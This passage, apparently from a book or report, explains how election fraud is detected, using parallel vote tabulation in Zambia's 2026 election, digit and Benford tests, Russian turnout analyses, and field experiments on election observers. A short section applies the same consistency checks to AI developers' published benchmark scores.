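Hichilema stood for re-election on 13 August 2026. The next day the authority suspended counting nationwide after reports of violence, according to The Citizen's *Zambia suspends vote counting nationwide citing violence* (2026). His main challenger, Brian Mundubile, claimed victory the same day based on his own party's parallel tabulation, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Opposition Leader Claims Election Victory Amid Reports of Violence* (2026).

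CCMG (2026) published its estimates on 20 August, after the official announcement. It had sent observers to 1,500 of the 13,529 polling stations, distributed proportionally across the provinces, and received reports from 1,491. Even if every voter at the nine missing stations had chosen the same candidate, that would have changed the candidate's estimated share by about a third of a percentage point.

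| | CCMG's estimate | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% ± 0.6 | 57.23% |
| Hichilema | 56.0% ± 1.7 | 60.5% |
| Mundubile | 42.3% ± 1.7 | 37.9% |
| Rejected ballots | 2.8% ± 0.1 | 2.5% |

So Mundubile had lost, and Hichilema had won more than the 50% he needed to avoid a second round, but the official figures were still wrong. With 8,786,300 registered voters, the gap in turnout is about 330,000 ballots.

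Zambians who support the same candidate are strongly clustered geographically, which widens the margin of error. The sample contained roughly 500,000 valid votes. If CCMG had picked those voters individually, the margin of error for Hichilema's share would have been under 0.2 points even at 99% confidence, but it was 1.7 points. Hichilema won one southern station by 473 votes to 2, while CCMG estimated that Mundubile had 64% in the eastern constituency of Lusangazi Central. Turnout varies much less from place to place, so its margin of error is narrower and added ballots are easier to detect in the turnout figures.

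CCMG traced the excess to 30 of the 226 constituencies, where official turnout was at least ten points above the top of its estimated range. In Solwezi North, the authority reported 93% turnout, against an estimate of 46% ± 4. These local estimates need some caution because the sample averaged fewer than seven stations per constituency, and Brothers and colleagues warn that a national sample is not generally meant for judging a single area. Constituencies just over the ten-point line might be there by chance, but a gap of more than 40 points is very hard to explain that way.

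The best evidence came from comparing individual stations. The authority had not systematically published station results, but observers obtained the tally centres' records for four constituencies, which included 24 of the sample stations. At 13 of these, the records matched the figures observers had copied on election night. At ten, Hichilema had gained votes, 178 on average, while the other candidates' figures stayed the same. His votes had gone from 186 to 486 at Lumpuma Primary School and from 158 to 258 at Chibanga Primary School, a difference of one digit in each case. At the remaining station, Mundubile had gained ten votes.

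Africa Confidential's *HH's poll overkill threatens legitimacy* (2026) described an emerging consensus that the ruling party had panicked about missing a two-thirds majority in parliament and stuffed ballots. The ten altered records suggest tampering after the station count, because stuffed ballots would already have been included in the count that observers copied at the station.

Two of the constituencies don't fit CCMG's list neatly. Kalomo Central is not among the 30, yet two of its five sample stations had extra votes, so the list may be too short. In Mongu Central the authority reported almost 90% turnout, compared with an estimate of 56%, but all nine sample stations matched. If the estimate is right, the extra votes were added at other stations or after the centre compiled its record. CCMG offers no explanation, but observers were in the sample stations all day, so anyone adding votes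 locally could have known which figures to leave alone.

### Fraud that a PVT misses

Zambia's discrepancy was large, but about 53,000 extra ballots would have stayed within CCMG's margin of error for turnout, enough to change the result of a close election. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy therefore rules out using a PVT to name the winner when the result lies within the margin of error.

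An incomplete list of polling stations causes a different problem. Suppose an authority gives observers its list and later adds 400 invented stations with 300 votes each, where no observer could have been present. The estimate may be accurate for the listed stations, but if the extra 120,000 votes push the official result outside the estimate's margin of error, the authority can claim that the new stations voted differently. Honest omissions matter too, and Brothers and colleagues recommend including polling stations abroad wherever there are enough emigrant voters to affect the outcome.

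A PVT also measures only the votes that officials counted. If armed men kept villagers at home or told them whom to vote for, the count at the station may still be accurate. A false count at the station goes into the estimate unless the observer notices it and reports it on the other part of the form.

### Finding one bad record

Estimating a national total takes hundreds of stations, but proving that someone tampered with the records can take far fewer. If a fraction f of the records is false and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

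1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a fraction f of records is false, each randomly picked record has a 1 − f chance of being clean, and the chance that all n picks are clean is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same 300 checks have only a 26% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/f checks.

In the four Zambian constituencies, 10 of the 24 records had extra votes for Hichilema. At that rate, a random sample of five records would have a 93% chance of including at least one of these. But checking a record requires comparing the observer's copy with the authority's, and CCMG had the authority's copies for only four constituencies. CCMG asked the authority to publish the records for all 226, along with images of every station's tally sheet.

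The formula works for any long list, including a list of computer chips, as long as the list is complete and the check always recognises a bad item. If the check catches only half of the bad items, the inspector needs to sample about twice as many items. Finding a single altered record proves tampering, but it doesn't prove that the wrong candidate won.

### Going back to the ballots

Even if two sets of records match perfectly, officials or machines may have misread the ballots. In the Philippines, where machines now count the votes, PPCRV, a church-based volunteer group, checked more than 61,000 election returns in 2025. It found that 99.909% of the paper and digital returns matched, according to PressOne.PH's *Election watchdog touts historic accuracy, flags ballot issues in 2025 polls* (2025). This is good evidence that the results were transmitted accurately. PPCRV (2025) pointed to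 a separate random manual audit to address voters' complaints that machines had recorded too many votes or unintended ones.

Risk-limiting audits extend this idea. Officials draw individual ballots at random, and people read them by eye until there is strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The rules cap the chance of confirming a false winner, often at 5%. Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017.

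Officials can draw ballots one at a time from the whole country or state, so clustering is no longer a problem. If the announced shares in a two-candidate race are right, a common version of the audit requires about 600 ballots on average for a ten-point lead and about 60,000 for a one-point lead.

The audit depends on the authority at every step. The authority must keep all the ballots secure, have a reliable list of where they are, let outsiders watch the draw, and open the randomly selected boxes. It must also accept a full hand count if the sample doesn't confirm the reported result. Citizen observers can use copied figures to run a PVT against an authority's wishes, but they can't audit ballots that the authority keeps locked in its warehouse.

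## Can unusual digits reveal invented numbers?

If the ballots are locked away and nobody has copied the tally sheets, the authority's published figures may be the only evidence left. An official who makes up a count of 437 has to choose the 7 as well as the 4, and people are bad at choosing digits at random. Digit tests check for the patterns this leaves. Related tests check for too many round percentages, or for a candidate whose share rises suspiciously with turnout. All of these tests require results from many polling stations or other small areas, and an assumption about what honest results look like.

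### Last digits

The last digit of a vote count is nearly random. Whether a candidate gets 431 votes or 438 may depend on chance events such as a voter missing a bus, so across many stations each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last in about a tenth of the counts. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, showed that this pattern holds for a wide range of honest results. It fails if many counts have only one or two digits, or nearly all fall within a very narrow range.

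People are bad at inventing random digits. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco cite, 458 students each wrote down 25 digits that were meant to be random. About 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen in only 8% of truly random sequences of that length. The US Office of Research Integrity examined three cases of suspected fabrication in medical research and found unevenly distributed last digits in the suspect data but not in comparable data from the same case. All three researchers eventually admitted wrongdoing or accepted the finding.

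Beber and Scacco found nothing unusual in Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election. They also examined handwritten result sheets from all 204 wards of Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, which observers had widely condemned. Far too many figures ended in 0. A fair election would produce digits as uneven as those in the ruling party's vote counts about 1% of the time, and digits as uneven as those in the main opposition party's counts less than 0.01% of the time. In Senegal, they found normal last digits in the 2000 presidential election and too many zeros in the 2007 election.

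The Nigerian results matched only part of what psychology predicts about invented numbers. People who make up numbers tend to avoid repeated digits, but pairs like 33 and 77 were, if anything, too common on the Nigerian sheets. When Beber and Scacco set aside the figures ending in 0, the remaining last digits were no longer significantly uneven. The evidence of fraud therefore depends on the excess of zeros, which could also come from tired officials rounding numbers.

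### Fraud or rounding?

Suppose that of 1,000 station counts, 130 end in 0, 130 end in 5, and each of the other eight digits comes last 92.5 times on average. In honest counts, each digit should come last about 100 times. The chi-square statistic measures the overall gap by squaring each digit's difference from the expected 100, dividing by 100, and adding up the results.

2 × 30²/100 + 8 × 7.5²/100 = 18 + 4.5 = 22.5

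(This is the lowest possible value, and it rises if the other eight digits also differ among themselves.) There are 9 degrees of freedom, because the counts for nine digits determine the tenth. Chance alone gives a value above 21.7 less than 1% of the time, so p is below 0.01 and most analysts would call the result significant.

Suppose that 75 of the 1,000 officials counted honestly and then rounded to the nearest five. Each digit appears 92.5 times among the other 925 counts, and the 75 rounded counts add 37.5 to both 0 and 5, which produces exactly the pattern above. No count is wrong by more than two votes, so the rounding could shift a candidate's total by at most 150 votes. The same digits would appear if 75 officials had invented their counts and favored round numbers, so the test can't distinguish this rounding from invented counts that could have shifted tens of thousands of votes.

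Beber and Scacco looked for other evidence to distinguish honest rounding from fraud. If an official rounds only the total, the parties' votes will no longer add up to it. But Nigerian wards with suspicious digits had no more addition errors than other wards. This suggests that someone had picked a round total and worked backwards to fill in the parties' votes. Beber and Scacco also argue that if honest West African officials habitually rounded, Senegal's 2000 figures should have had extra zeros too. The comparison with Senegal's 2007 election is less convincing, because fraud was suspected there but never established, and observers from the regional bloc ECOWAS had called that election "sufficiently free and transparent".

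A careful forger can pass the test by letting a computer choose the last digits, or by leaving them unchanged. In at least two of the altered Zambian records, only the first digit had changed, so the last digits were still the ones honest officials had written. Beber and Scacco accept that their test catches only figures people invent outright, without an algorithm. Mack and Stoetzer, in *Detecting election fraud*, tested last-digit analysis and concluded that it cannot reliably identify fraud.

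### Benford's law and the second digit

In many kinds of data, numbers begin with small digits much more often than with large ones. If $100 doubles every year, its value begins with a 1 for twelve months, with a 2 for about seven, and with a 9 for less than two. Benford's law describes this pattern, giving the probability that a number begins with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A longer formula gives the probabilities for the second digit.

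| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (%) | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Second (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The first-digit version doesn't work for polling stations. If each station has about 1,000 voters and two candidates are nearly tied, most of their counts will begin with a 4 or a 5 even in an honest election. Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, therefore proposed testing the second digit, whose average under Benford's law is 4.187. The blog post *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006) reproduces the abstract of Mebane's original paper, in which he judged the test useful for precinct counts but not for individual voting machines. He had found precinct results from Florida that fitted the law. He also warned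 that the test would miss some kinds of fraud and could flag honest counts.

*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) argues that the problem is much worse than that. The paper simulated two-candidate elections, some honest and some in which the winner stole an average of 15% of the loser's votes. When the simulated districts varied in size, the test flagged 57 of 170 sets of honest counts and 68 of 170 sets of rigged ones. If you initially put the chance that a set of counts was rigged at 50%, a flag would raise your estimate only to 54%.

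The evidence from real elections is more persuasive than the simulations. In Ukraine's presidential runoff of November 2004, the election authority credited Viktor Yanukovich with 1.1 million votes that never appeared on a parallel computer system in the president's office. The supreme court ordered a new vote, which was held in December under heavy observation. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in the fraudulent round and 4.39 in the rerun, so the test would have flagged the rerun instead of the fraudulent round.

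In Ukraine's 2007 parliamentary election, officials in the Donetsk region moved at least 100,000 votes from Yanukovich's Party of Regions to its Socialist allies, to help them over the 3% threshold for seats. Stolen votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total there, yet the average second digit of the Socialists' precinct counts was a normal 4.08. The Party of Regions, with at most a tenth of its votes altered, had a low average of 3.66. The party won more than 1,000 votes at 530 precincts, and many of those counts must have been something like 1,050 or 1,180, with a second digit of 0 or 1. Precinct size can therefore affect the second digit more than a large fraud does.

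Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, conceded his critics' main point, that a second-digit average different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. He also accepted that, strictly speaking, Benford's law doesn't apply to vote counts. Votes for president in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, and "no reasonable person" believes that massive fraud there went unnoticed. But Mebane objected to his critics' methods. Their simulation used normal distributions, whose second digits don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. Some of their simulated precincts had 20,000 voters, far more than any real one, and the 2004 Ukrainian figures were for whole counties. Mebane thinks second digits could still be useful if analysts first worked out what to expect in each election, for instance where supporters of a small party vote tactically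 for a bigger one.

The criticism of the 2004 figures is fair, but the Donetsk figures came from precincts, and Mebane's reply doesn't address them. Until someone can predict the second digits of an honest election, there is little to compare the actual digits with.

Recent work has tested other digits and other data. *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) proposes testing the last two digits together, partly because first-digit tests need numbers that span a wide range. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) applies new tests to the values that traders declare, which are more likely to follow Benford's law. These tests are slightly less able to detect fabrication, but they raise fewer false alarms over rounded or truncated figures. Election analysts would benefit from making the same trade-off.

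### Too many round percentages

Rounding is a much weaker excuse when the suspicious numbers are percentages, because Russian tally sheets record counts of ballots but no percentages. A polling station with 974 registered voters has 70% turnout if 682 vote. An honest but lazy official might round that to 680, which is 69.8%. To get almost exactly 70%, someone has to choose the percentage first and then work out how many ballots it requires.

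In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) examined seven Russian national elections between 2000 and 2012. They counted the polling stations where either the turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. This would happen by chance at about 19% of stations, but that figure can be wrong for small stations. If a station has exactly 100 registered voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. To account for this, they simulated each election 10,000 times, using each station's official result to set the probability that a voter there would turn out and the probability that they would vote for the winner.

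The elections of 2000 and 2003 looked normal. From 2004 onwards, about 1,000 more stations than expected had round-number results, and almost 2,000 more in 2008, which was more than in any of the 10,000 simulations. Most of the excess was at percentages above 70, with the tallest peaks at multiples of five. Results just above a whole number were also more common than results just below one, as you would expect if officials were trying to reach a target. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland showed no excess.

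Kobak and colleagues also removed every station with a round ballot count or a round number of voters, and the excess hardly shrank. This rules out the innocent rounding that casts doubt on the Nigerian result. Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions, so they suspect pressure from regional officials. Their method can't measure how many votes were false, because many dishonest stations don't report round percentages, and even at those that do, some of the votes are real.

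### Turnout and vote share

Measuring the fraud requires a different assumption, one about turnout. At an imaginary station with 1,000 registered voters, 400 people vote and 120 of them (30%) choose the ruling party. Officials then add 300 ballots for that party. Turnout rises from 40% to 70%, and the party's share rises to 420 out of 700 (60%). On a chart with turnout along the bottom and the party's share up the side, the station moves up and to the right. If this happens at thousands of stations, they form a long tail.

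Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities*, built a model that estimates how much ballot stuffing would explain such a chart. The model also covers what they call extreme fraud, where a station reports nearly 100% turnout and nearly every vote for one party. Kobak and colleagues found both patterns in Russia after 2004. When they left out the 15 regions with the most round percentages, the cluster near 100% vanished and the link between turnout and vote share became much weaker. Because the two tests rely on different assumptions, their agreement on the same places is better evidence than either result alone.

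The model's results have also differed between two votes in the same country. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found signs of ballot stuffing and pressure on voters. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found no significant sign of stuffing in the later vote.

Honest elections can produce a tail too, if a party is popular in the kinds of places where most people vote. The pattern was very strong in Russia's September 2026 parliamentary election. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) plotted preliminary results from 82,124 polling stations. In 2021, most stations formed a core with turnout of 35–40% and about 30% for the ruling party, United Russia. By 2026, the core was much smaller, at about 35% for United Russia,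 and the tail was much denser. Meduza calls this an anomaly rather than proof of falsification, but notes that suspicious turnout can disappear when an observer is present.

Sergey Shpilkin, one of Kobak's co-authors, developed a way to estimate the number of false votes from the tail. It treats the core as honest and assumes that the other parties' votes are real everywhere. At the imaginary station, the other parties have 280 votes. If their real support is 70%, the ruling party should have 120 votes, so 300 of its 420 are false. Meduza's *United Russia would have won just 34% in State Duma elections* (2026) reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe applied this method to the 2026 results and put United Russia at about 34%, compared with almost 58% officially. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, put the party at about 35% and estimated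 that 18 million of its 30 million paper votes were possibly false.

*Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) reports other estimates as low as 9 million. Ivan Shukshin, an election analyst who learned from Shpilkin, declined to use the method in Moscow because it detects stuffed ballots, whereas all 73 altered results he found there involved moving votes from one party to another. If officials at the imaginary station had moved 100 votes to the ruling party instead of adding 300, the party's share would have risen to 55%, but turnout would have stayed at 40%, leaving the station among those the method treats as honest.

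### False alarms in the United States and Bolivia

On 7 November 2020, as Joe Biden was winning the US presidential election, a website published an article headlined "Joe Biden's votes violate Benford's Law (Mathematics)". The article relied on precinct results, and political scientists had known for years that Benford's law for first digits fails on such data. Truth or Fiction's *Does Benford's Law Prove Election Fraud in Biden Votes?* describes how the claim spread on Twitter. *Vote Data Patterns used to Delegitimize the Election Results*, by Bak-Coleman, Wack and colleagues, discusses similar charts of first digits from selected counties. Mebane examined several of the circulating datasets and found essentially no evidence of fraud.

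Another version of the claim used Biden's county totals in Pennsylvania. *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections* notes that county totals usually run from three digits to seven, so the law has some chance of fitting. But Pennsylvania has only 67 counties. Benford's law predicts that about three of the totals will begin with a 9, and a difference of one or two from that number means very little. Someone who runs enough tests will also find anomalies by chance. Testing two candidates in 50 states at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if every total followed the law. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, examined the prominent statistical claims about the election and found no evidence of systematic fraud.

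Professional observers from the Organization of American States raised a more serious false alarm about Bolivia's presidential election of October 2019. Evo Morales needed a ten-point lead to avoid a second round, and late-counted votes took him just past it. The observers called the late trend inexplicable. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* argued that support for Morales jumped sharply after the first 95% of votes were counted. Morales resigned the next month amid protests.

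Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, found that the jump at 95% came from errors in the analysts' own methods and code. There was a real but gradual shift towards Morales. Most of this shift disappeared once they accounted for region and how rural each area was, because places that reported late also favoured him. Nearly the same pattern had appeared in the previous election, which nobody had contested. The underlying mistake, which they call the early-count mirage, is to believe that an early lead will last unless someone cheats.

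Other researchers have since claimed to find fraud in the same count by different statistical methods. Rosnick (2022) tested the methods of one such analysis, by Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, on artificial election data that contained no fraud, and they still reliably "found" it. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, rejected a later version of the argument because, among other problems, the groups it compared were already converging before the supposed fraud began. Testing a method on clean data takes little effort, and observers should do it before they publish an accusation. These checks don't show that Bolivia's election was clean, only that the timing of the votes was poor evidence of fraud.

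### Scores that AI developers publish

AI developers publish few numbers that suit digit tests. A developer might publish a hundred test scores with a new model, and software calculates most of them. If 13 of 100 scores ended in 0 and another 13 in 5, chi-square would be only 2.25, and even the 5% significance level requires 16.9. With the same shares of each digit, chi-square grows in proportion to the number of scores, so it would take about 750 scores to reach that level. And if a developer used a script to invent its scores, their last digits would look random.

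Digit tests work better on records that people type in, such as the hours testers spent trying to break a safeguard or the marks human graders gave a model's answers. The misconduct cases in medical research involved data of this kind. A verifier would need the raw records and would have to allow for honest rounding, such as a tester writing "30 minutes" for 28.

Simple arithmetic is more useful for checking published scores. On a test with 198 questions, a model that gets 146 right scores 73.7%, and one that gets 147 right scores 74.2%. No single run can score 74.0%. Only 199 of the 1,001 one-decimal figures from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible scores on this test, so someone who makes up a score without considering this has roughly an 80% chance of choosing an impossible one. Psychologists use the same idea, called the GRIM test, to check averages in journal articles.

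A developer could still report a score of 74.0% honestly. Two runs with 146 and 147 correct answers average 74.0%. So does a single run with 145 correct answers if the developer dropped two faulty questions and marked the model out of 196. Some tests also give partial credit. A seemingly impossible score is a reason to ask the developer how it calculated the figure, just as a surplus of zeros is a reason to ask for the tally sheets.

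Averaging scores over several runs quickly weakens the check. With five runs of the 198-question test, nearly every one-decimal score becomes possible. If the developer published two decimals, only about one figure in ten would be possible, and the check would work again. Developers could report the number of runs, the number of questions and a second decimal place with almost no effort and without revealing any secrets.

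Scores for parts of a test also have to agree with the total. Suppose 110 of the 198 questions are on chemistry and 88 on physics, and a developer reports 80.0% and 75.0%. That is 88 correct answers in chemistry and 66 in physics, or 77.8% overall. If the developer reports 79.3% overall, at least one of the figures is wrong or comes from a different run, even though 79.3% is a possible score by itself. Election observers do the same when they check that the parties' votes add up to the total on the tally sheet.

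Nobody seems to have published a case in which a check like this exposed a false AI score. A developer who wanted to deceive could easily pass it. It could invent a score of 79.3% and adjust the chemistry and physics scores to fit. It could also run the test 20 times and report only the best result, which would be a real score with correct arithmetic. Catching either deception would require an independent rerun or the complete records of the original runs.

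The Russian method might eventually have a use in AI, because it can detect signs that people were aiming at a target. Kobak and colleagues suggest applying it to other data where percentages matter. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous abilities. If many developers then reported scores of 48% or 49% but hardly any reported 51%, the gap would need explaining. Some developers might have retrained their models to lower the score, which could be what the rule was meant to achieve. Others might have kept changing the test conditions until the score fell below 50%. Telling which had happened would require each developer's earlier scores, and distinguishing the gap from chance would require far more published results than exist now.

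## Do observers prevent cheating or move it elsewhere?

Digit tests look for signs of cheating after an election, whereas an observer at a polling station may deter some of it, since officials take a bigger risk when someone is watching. But officials may instead displace the cheating to an unobserved station nearby or to the weeks before the vote, without lowering the total amount. To tell deterrence from displacement, researchers have sent observers to randomly chosen places and compared the results.

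### Moscow and Armenia

For Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues randomly selected 185 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations, and citizen observers covered 156 of them. According to the team's summary for FREE Policy Briefs, the vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was 10.8 percentage points lower at the observed stations, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. The party's official share in the city was 46.6%. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) adds that the party would have lost its majority in parliament if its share had been 5 points lower nationwide.

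The gap could be smaller than the actual amount of fraud, because observers can miss cheating or fail to stop it. It could also be larger if the 29 stations without observers were the ones where officials had most to hide, since the other 156 would then have been cleaner even without observers.

Moving fraud to other stations would hardly affect the 10.8-point gap, because the observers covered only 5% of the city's polling stations. If officials had taken every vote they could not add at the 156 observed stations and added it at the other 3,008, those stations would have gained about half a point each on average. The gap would still be close to the amount of cheating at a typical unobserved station, but the total for Moscow would not have changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much fraud there was, but it is weak evidence that observers reduced it.

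Displacement matters more when observers cover a large part of the country. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, foreign observers from the OSCE visited about 42% of polling stations in the first round. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, treated this as a natural experiment because the staff who drew up each team's list did not know how the stations were likely to vote. President Robert Kocharian averaged 54.2% of the vote at unobserved stations and 5.9 points less at observed ones. Observers visited 70% of stations in the capital and about a quarter in the Shirak region, but the gap was almost as large after Hyde controlled for urban areas.

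The effect also lasted into the runoff two weeks later, when Kocharian did about 4 percentage points worse at stations that observers had visited only in the first round than at stations they never visited. Officials may have expected the observers to return.

Kocharian's official share in the first round was 49.48%, just short of the 50% he needed to win outright. Hyde suggests that the observers may have forced the runoff, but this is true only if most of the cheating they prevented did not happen at other stations instead. If officials moved all of it to unobserved stations, Kocharian's national share would have been the same without observers. In that case, assuming stations of equal size, his share at the observed stations would have dropped by about 3.4 points, and the rest of the gap between observed and unobserved stations would have come from extra cheating at the unobserved ones.

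Observers can also change results for reasons unrelated to fraud, as the *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* warns about the Armenian figures. Few people expected fraud in Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, yet the incumbent's share was 6.5 points higher where observers went, according to an earlier experiment listed in *All Eyes on Them* (Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro, 2022). Perhaps officials followed the rules more closely in front of foreigners, but the gap should not be read as a measure of ballot stuffing.

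Some experiments have found hardly any effect. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, randomly assigned 768 observers across 21 Russian cities in the same 2011 election and found only small effects on turnout and the vote for the ruling party, United Russia. An evaluation of Golos, a Russian monitoring group unrelated to the Belarusian platform of that name, found little evidence that its observers had prevented ballot stuffing, although United Russia did worse at the stations they observed (published by USAID, the American aid agency, 2022). Observers can only prevent fraud that would otherwise have happened at the station, and Moscow may have had much more of it than other cities.

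### Near and far

A simple comparison of observed and unobserved polling stations can mislead badly. For example, a party might plan to stuff 100 ballots at each of 100 stations, or 10,000 in all. Observers go to 20 stations chosen at random, and the party's agents stuff nothing there. They move 1,500 of the 2,000 ballots planned for those stations to 30 unobserved stations nearby, adding 50 at each, and give up on the other 500. The remaining 50 stations are too far away to take extra ballots, so they get 100 each, as planned.

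The 80 unobserved stations now have 9,500 false ballots, an average of about 119. Someone who compares them with the observed stations will conclude that each observer prevented about 119 false ballots and that the 20 observers together prevented 2,375, when the true reduction is 500.

The distant stations have 100 false ballots each, which is what every station would have had without observers. The observed stations have 100 fewer each, so the observers kept out 2,000 false ballots in total. The nearby stations have 50 more each than the distant ones, so 1,500 of those 2,000 ballots were moved there.

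This works only if the distant stations are unaffected. Agents with cars and phones can cover a whole district, so a careful experiment also needs districts with no observers.

### Ghana's voter register

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, by Ichino and Schündeln, reports an experiment of this kind from 2008, when Ghana was registering voters for a close election. The election authority had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some people had re-registered by mistake after losing their cards, but the parties also accused each other of driving supporters to centres where they had no right to register. Extra names on the register make it easier to add fake votes later without producing a suspiciously high turnout.

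The researchers worked with a Ghanaian coalition of citizen observers and chose which areas to observe in two stages. They first put 39 constituencies into groups of three with similar past results, and drew one from each group to receive observers. Within those 13 constituencies, they then picked about a quarter of the electoral areas at random. This gave 77 areas assigned to an observer, 199 unobserved areas in the same constituencies, and 592 areas in constituencies without observers. The observers arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit. Bad roads and confusion over the schedule kept them from reaching 12 of the 77 assigned areas.

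Ichino and Schündeln measured the register's growth since 2004, which averaged 25.7%. The table shows how much lower growth was in each kind of area than in the constituencies without observers. "Nearby" means within five kilometres.

| Electoral area | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area nearby | −7.6 |
| Observed, one other observed area nearby | −5.9 |
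| Unobserved, no observed area nearby | −4.1 |
| Unobserved, one observed area nearby | −1.4 |

Observers each cut growth in voter registration by 3.5 points in the area they observed. Each also raised it by 2.7 points in unobserved areas nearby, which suggests that party agents took their supporters to register there instead. Honest voters had little reason to go elsewhere, because the law required them to register where they lived. The remaining effect was a drop of 4.1 points across the whole constituency, which may mean that agents became more careful once they heard observers were around.

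The researchers estimate that the observers kept a net 4,600 names off the register in the 13 constituencies. Similar coverage nationwide might have kept off 87,000, more than the final margin in the presidential runoff, though they caution that their constituencies were not representative. The net reduction depends on the constituency-wide effect, the least certain result (p = 0.086). Without it, the increases in 199 unobserved areas would have outweighed the decreases in 77 observed ones.

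A simple comparison would have been misleading here too, but in the opposite direction from the example above. When Ichino and Schündeln did not account for neighbouring areas, observed areas grew only 1.6 points less than unobserved ones in the same constituencies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many observed areas were near other observed areas, and seem to have received some of the people whom agents had steered away from those neighbours.

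### Where parties can move fraud

In *Electoral fraud or violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2019) studied the voting itself in Ghana's next election, in 2012. They found that citizen observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. The experiment covered 1,794 polling stations, 1,230 of them with observers. According to Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro's summary, turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at observed stations, and suspiciously high turnout was 3.3 to 4.7 percentage points less common.

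Observers in Ghana reduced fraud overall, although parties moved some of it to polling stations without observers. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a brief from a network of researchers who run field experiments, reports that overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose by only 13% at unobserved stations, even in districts with many observers.

The average combines opposite results from two kinds of district. In the strongholds of the two main parties, fraud at unobserved stations rose sharply when observers were nearby. In competitive districts it fell, so observers there deterred fraud even at stations they did not visit. Asunka and colleagues argue that moving fraud requires a local network, which a party has where it dominates but often lacks where it faces strong rivals. Violence needs less organisation, and in competitive areas party activists did move it to stations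 without observers.

### A warning instead of a visit

The threat of a check can also deter cheating. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, candidates with friends in the election administration could get their totals changed after the local count. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) tested a method called photo quick count. Field staff photographed the tally sheets posted at polling centres and compared them with the official figures after aggregation, according to a summary of the study hosted by J-PAL, a research network.

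The experiment covered 471 polling centres in 19 of the country's 34 provinces. Managers at 238 randomly chosen centres received a letter explaining the method and warning that it would be used. According to Callen and Long, the letters reduced theft of election materials by about 60% and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25%. Because the researchers collected the same kind of evidence at centres with and without a letter, they could measure the effect of the warning itself.

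The letters made one method of cheating riskier. The American Prospect quotes an account in the online magazine Slate saying that determined candidates had turned to others.

Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro asked ordinary citizens in Colombia to monitor the 2019 mayoral elections. Before the vote, they bought Facebook advertisements in 698 municipalities. In 473 of these, chosen at random, the advertisements carried a call to report irregularities, information about MOE Colombia's reporting website, or both. In the other 225, they carried only a reminder to vote. In some places, candidates also received letters two months earlier about the coming advertising campaign.

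The share of municipalities with at least one report rose by 10.6 points. The share where the media mentioned an irregularity fell from 16% to about 10%, mostly because there were fewer stories about vote buying. Candidates whom locals had rated more likely than their rivals to cheat lost about 2.5 points of the vote.

The researchers also tested second digits against Benford's law, and the share of municipalities that failed dropped by 8.7 points. In the comparison group, 52% failed, which is further evidence that failing the test doesn't prove fraud. But innocent deviations should be equally common in both groups, so the test is more useful for comparing randomly assigned groups than for accusing a single town.

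The letters gave candidates two months to find other ways to cheat. If candidates had switched to other visible methods, municipalities with letters should have had more irregularities in news reports than municipalities with only the advertisements. They had slightly fewer, though the difference could be chance. Better-hidden cheating would not appear in news reports, so this is only partial evidence that cheating did not move elsewhere.

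Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro estimate that lowering a suspect candidate's vote share by one percentage point costs $0.70 per polling station, compared with at least $545 with observers. The $545 figure combines the Moscow result with the price of European Union missions, but the Moscow observers were local citizens, who cost much less than a foreign delegation.

### Cheating before election day

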